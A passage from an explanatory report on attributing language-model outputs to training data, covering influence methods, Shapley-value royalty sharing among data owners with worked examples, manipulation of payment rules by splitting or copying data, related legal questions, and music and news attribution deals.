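The methods certainly account for some of the gap. When the facts were new and only a known set of documents could have taught them, TracIn found the sources almost perfectly. Yu and colleagues later raised recall from nearly zero to 1.00 in one of their tests by changing how a score treats tokens the model has already learned. On the Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's corrections improved its rank score and its effect on the answer's probability. If the influential passages and the supporting ones were unrelated, we would not expect a better estimate of influence to find more supporting passages.

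But better methods probably won't close the gap completely. Chang and colleagues measured the small effect of the annotated supporting sentences by taking actual training steps, so errors in the influence scores cannot explain it. That test covers only the end of training. Yu and colleagues avoided this limitation by retraining, and found that removing the examples EK-FAC ranked highest lowered accuracy about five times as much as removing every example annotated as stating the facts. In a separate fine-tuning test, Ruis and colleagues found that removing documents chosen by influence lowered a model's accuracy on reasoning and reading comprehension more than removing random ones.

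The best interpretation probably depends on the answer. If a fact appears in only one or two training documents and nothing else would suggest it, an attribution method that ranks those documents low has most likely failed. If the model can guess the answer from a name, or work it out with a procedure it learned elsewhere, there may be no document that both states the answer and had much influence on the model's output.

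A more decisive experiment would pretrain two models, one without the passages that state a set of facts and the other without an equal number of influential passages that do not state them. Comparing the log-likelihoods that the two models assign to the same answers would show which group of passages mattered more over the whole of training. This is far too expensive for an 8-billion-parameter model, but feasible for a small one.

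## Sharing credit for a generated text among data owners

A developer who wants to pay the owners of training data needs a rule for converting influence into payment. In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) propose dividing the revenue from a generated work according to how much each owner's data raised the work's likelihood. In return, the owners let the developer train on their material.

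### The value of a set of owners

For each set S of data owners, the developer trains a model on their data and computes the log-likelihood that the model gives to the finished work y after the prompt x.

$$v(S) = \log p_S(y \mid x)$$

Every model, including the one for the empty set, can also be trained on public-domain text. If training involves random choices, Wang and colleagues average v over training runs.

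Suppose there are two owners, A and B.

| Owners whose data the model uses | Log-likelihood of the work |
|---|---|
| Neither | −120 |
| A only | −90 |
| B only | −100 |
| Both | −85 |

Suppose training on data from two owners, A and B, raises the log-likelihood of a generated text by 35. A's data adds 30 if it comes first, but only 15 if the model already has B's. B's data adds 20 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second. An owner's Shapley value is the average of what their data adds over every order in which the owners could join.

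$$\phi_A = \frac{30+15}{2} = 22.5, \qquad \phi_B = \frac{20+5}{2} = 12.5$$

For a set N of n owners, the general formula is as follows.

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

An owner's Shapley royalty share is its value divided by the total, with negative values set to zero.

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{\max(\phi_i, 0)}{\sum_j \max(\phi_j, 0)}$$

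A therefore receives 64 per cent and B 36 per cent. Leaving out one owner at a time would credit A with only 15 of the total 35 and B with only 5, with the remaining 15 credited to nobody. If A and B held identical data, that method would give each of them zero, as with the two identical biographies in the earlier example, whereas the Shapley value would give each half the credit.

The Shapley value is the only rule with all four of these properties: the owners' values add up to the total, owners who always make the same difference get the same value, an owner who makes no difference gets nothing, and an owner's value for two works together is the sum of their values for each. Deng and colleagues note in their survey that most influence functions lack the first property.

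These properties don't justify using log-likelihood. Wang and colleagues use it in place of the revenue that each set of owners could have earned, which nobody knows. Taking the logarithm also changes how the credit is split. With plain probabilities, A and B would get 50.3 and 49.7 per cent, because the work is about 150 times as likely with both archives as with A's alone.

The developer needs a share too. Wang and colleagues suggest adding it as another player, without whom no set of owners has any value. In the example, the developer would then receive 57 per cent, A 29 per cent and B 14 per cent. This split follows from the assumption that the developer is indispensable, so it is closer to a bargaining position than a measurement.

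### Avoiding a model for every combination

The exact calculation needs a model for every combination of owners, so five owners require 32 models and twenty require more than a million. Wang and colleagues therefore think the scheme suits a handful of large owners. In their experiments, they fine-tuned a shared base model on each combination instead of pretraining a new one. A developer could reuse these models for every later text. To estimate each owner's share of a day's revenue, the developer could score a random sample of transactions. With more owners, the developer could sample some of the orders in which they might join.

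Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) avoid the extra models in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*. Their method, In-Run Data Shapley, computes a Shapley value for each document in a training step and adds up the values across steps. To first order, the effects of documents within a step are additive, so a document's value is the sum of its own effects over the steps that used it.

$$\phi_d \approx \sum_{t\,:\,d\in\text{batch }t} \eta_t\, \nabla\log p(y \mid x;\theta_t)^{\top}\,\nabla \log p(d;\theta_t)$$

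TracIn approximates the same quantity from saved checkpoints. On GPT-2, the first-order formula generally predicted the effect of a single step with an error below 10 per cent. The values apply to one particular model, not to an average over training runs.

However, a document's value now depends on when training reached it. In the GPT-2 experiments, general text made a relatively large contribution early on, whatever the task, and more relevant text dominated later. As *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out, the calculation also requires the text being explained to be available before training starts. A royalty concerns text that a user requests long afterwards, so the developer would have to repeat the training run or save many of its states.

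### What the experiments showed

For their language test, Wang and colleagues pretrained a model with 410 million parameters on general web text. They then treated each of five collections as belonging to a different owner: PubMed abstracts, full PubMed articles, Wikipedia, GitHub code and proceedings of the European Parliament.

For an abstract about how the spine moves on a treadmill, the PubMed abstracts had the highest Shapley value, followed by the full articles. Wikipedia had a small positive value, and the parliamentary proceedings had a negative one. For a parliamentary speech in Swedish, the proceedings had a high value and the other sources had values close to zero. GitHub had the highest value for text from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with many posts about code.

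The rankings are sensible, but the test was easy because the collections differ in subject, format and even language. The results therefore do not show whether the method could divide a royalty between two crime novelists. The test also used existing documents from known collections rather than text the model had generated.

Shares don't reflect how much the owners' data contributed in total. Values of 0.02 and 0.01 produce the same shares as values of 20 and 10. In their image experiments, Wang and colleagues trained a model on logos from four brands, then generated logos for Coca-Cola and DHL, which were not among the four. The four owners received nearly equal shares, which they regard as the right outcome because no owner was favoured. But if the developer pays out a fixed part of the price, the four brands collect as much for a logo their data barely influenced as for any other. A payment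 scheme should therefore also take the total into account, and perhaps pay nothing when it is close to zero.

### Paying for ordinary language

The log-likelihood counts every token, including those nobody would think of crediting. Suppose a story has 200 tokens. A news archive raises the log-probability of 195 ordinary tokens by 0.1 each, for a total of 19.5. A novel raises the log-probability of the other five tokens, which name an invented city, by 2 each, for a total of 10. If these effects add up and the royalty is divided in proportion to them, the archive's owner gets 66 per cent and the novelist gets 34, although the city is the only distinctive thing in the story.

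A good baseline model reduces this problem, because it has already learned ordinary English from public text. But the choice of public text then affects the shares, as these invented figures show.

| Public text in every model | Neither | A only | B only | Both | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary selection | −120 | −90 | −100 | −85 | 64% | 36% |
| Almost none | −400 | −90 | −100 | −85 | 52% | 48% |
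| Selection with much text like A's | −95 | −88 | −86 | −83 | 42% | 58% |

In the second row, either archive alone is large enough to teach the model English, so most of the credit is for English and the shares are almost equal. In the third, public text already supplies much of what A would have added. As Wang and colleagues note, subtracting the baseline's log-likelihood leaves the Shapley values unchanged, because the same number cancels in every difference. Changing the baseline's training data does change them, so owners would have good reason to dispute what that data should include.

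### Splitting and copying data

Wang and colleagues assumed that owners are honest, but warned that some might split or duplicate their data to gain a larger share. In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) proved that splitting, which they call a shell company attack, raises an owner's expected total share when the benefit of additional data levels off in a certain way.

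Suppose A and B each hold two of four interchangeable documents, and that one, two, three or four documents are worth 16, 24, 28 or 30 in total. A and B each get 15 in credit. If B registers its two documents under separate companies, A's credit falls to 14 and B's companies get 16 in total, although the data is the same.

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with logos and split each of the Google and Sprite image sets between two owners. For a Vodafone logo, Google and Sprite then received larger total shares than Vodafone. The researchers proposed calculating a Shapley value for every item and adding up the values of each owner's items, so that the grouping does not affect the totals. They proved that this is the only rule that satisfies their conditions for fairness between groups.

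The fast algorithm still needs somewhat more evaluations than there are items, and each evaluation can require training a model. This may be feasible for a hundred images, but not for millions of documents. The rule also depends on what counts as one item, so an owner might still gain by splitting every article in two.

Copying is harder to prevent. If a third party, C, copies A's archive and registers the copy, and the duplicates do not change the model, A and C each get 36 per cent and B gets 29. A loses almost half of its income to C, which contributed nothing. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates first, but say that a general defence against copying remains an open problem.

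Developers can also affect the shares. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) tested a small model and found that ordinary further training can reduce the payments that attribution methods assign to authors. They did not test the Shapley royalty share.

### Contribution and copying in law

A high share is not evidence of copyright infringement. Infringement depends on whether someone copied protected expression, whereas the share measures how much an owner's data raised the likelihood of the generated text. Influential documents often do not state what the model said. Wang and colleagues, in their work on In-Run Data Shapley, found that a training text still contributed substantially to the likelihood of a complete rewrite on the same topic. They conclude that some owners deserve a royalty even if the output does not closely resemble their work. This is an argument for a new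 kind of payment, not a finding that the rewrite infringes copyright.

A low share does not rule out copying either. If a hundred owners hold the same poem and the model reproduces it word for word, each may receive about 1 per cent of the credit.

No documented court decision relies on a likelihood or a Shapley value to establish copying or set a payment. The documented disputes concern more familiar questions, such as who is responsible for infringement. In a German case about song lyrics, OpenAI argued that users were responsible for any infringement their prompts caused. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) report in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* that this argument failed against GEMA, an association of composers, lyricists and music publishers.

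### Which parts of a text need credit

Wührl and colleagues ask who needs attribution and what for before asking how to calculate it. A novelist may want money, an academic may want citations, and a user may want to avoid plagiarism. A blanket licence can pay the novelist without tracing any particular text, but it doesn't help the academic's reputation.

The framework has three steps. First, the people and organisations involved agree on a use, such as fact-checking or help with fiction. Next, they negotiate what attribution should achieve. Finally, they choose what to attribute, how to link it to sources and which sources to show first. The unit to attribute might be a claim in news, or a character or story arc in fiction.

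They describe three possible grounds for giving credit:

- the output resembles the work
- the work causally influenced the model
- the developer used the work at all

Credit can be based on causal influence, on resemblance to the generated text, or on any use of an owner's data. The Shapley royalty share uses causal influence, but resemblance is easier for people to check. Crediting any use takes the least computation, as long as developers disclose their data, and it could support a flat fee.

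When many sources qualify, Wührl and colleagues would favour rare elements over common ones, older works over later copies, and sources that share more context with the output. They would choose at random only if too many candidates remained. Favouring rare elements would help the novelist with the invented city, and favouring older works would reduce the reward for copying A's archive. But the model may have learned the passage from a later copy, and then crediting the oldest version would not measure influence.

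In the paper's example of a writing assistant, authors get a licence fee for training and a small payment whenever a suggestion closely resembles a rare element of their work. They get no payment when the assistant corrects a user's grammar. Most authors would probably consider this fairer than a royalty on every token. But the scheme depends on programs that can recognise similar characters and plots across a huge corpus. The researchers call the scheme a "moonshot" and did not build it.

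### Payment schemes in use

The clearest example for text is ProRata, which runs an answer engine and has an agreement with an organisation that represents 99 per cent of the Danish news industry. Wührl and colleagues report that the financial terms are private, but that ProRata's website promises partners half of its revenue. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves articles and gives them to the model, so ProRata knows which articles were supplied and does not have to work out what the model learned in training.

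Music companies have gone further towards attribution. In July 2026, the Canadian collecting society SOCAN approved Musical AI as an attribution partner. According to ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026), Musical AI reports which works influenced a track, and these reports can feed into royalty calculations. The headline of Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026) suggests that payments will come later. ArtistDirect's *Warner Music Group Acquires AI Attribution Startup Sureel AI* (2026) reports that Warner Music bought another attribution company, Sureel AI, in June. A month later, Sureel and the distributor Symphonic announced a plan to share AI revenue with independent artists, according to WebWire's *Sureel AI and Symphonic Distribution Unlock ‘Fair AI’ Licensing Revenue*. None of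 these articles gives evidence that these companies' attribution scores predict what would happen if a model were trained without a song.

Owners can also be paid without any scores. The stock-image company Shutterstock shares revenue through a Contributor Fund. Licensing deals are another option, but according to *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025), it is inconceivable for now that every blog or small newspaper could negotiate with each large developer.

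Even an accurate payment rule can have unwelcome effects. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells both creators' work and AI-generated alternatives. If the platform doesn't pay for data, it has to protect the sales of the weaker creator, who would otherwise leave and withdraw her work from training. Once it shares AI revenue with her, it can keep training on her work while her sales fall to zero. Both creators earn more, but consumers are worse off. The model has only two creators and one platform, so it shows that compensation could have this effect, but not how large the effect would be in a real market.
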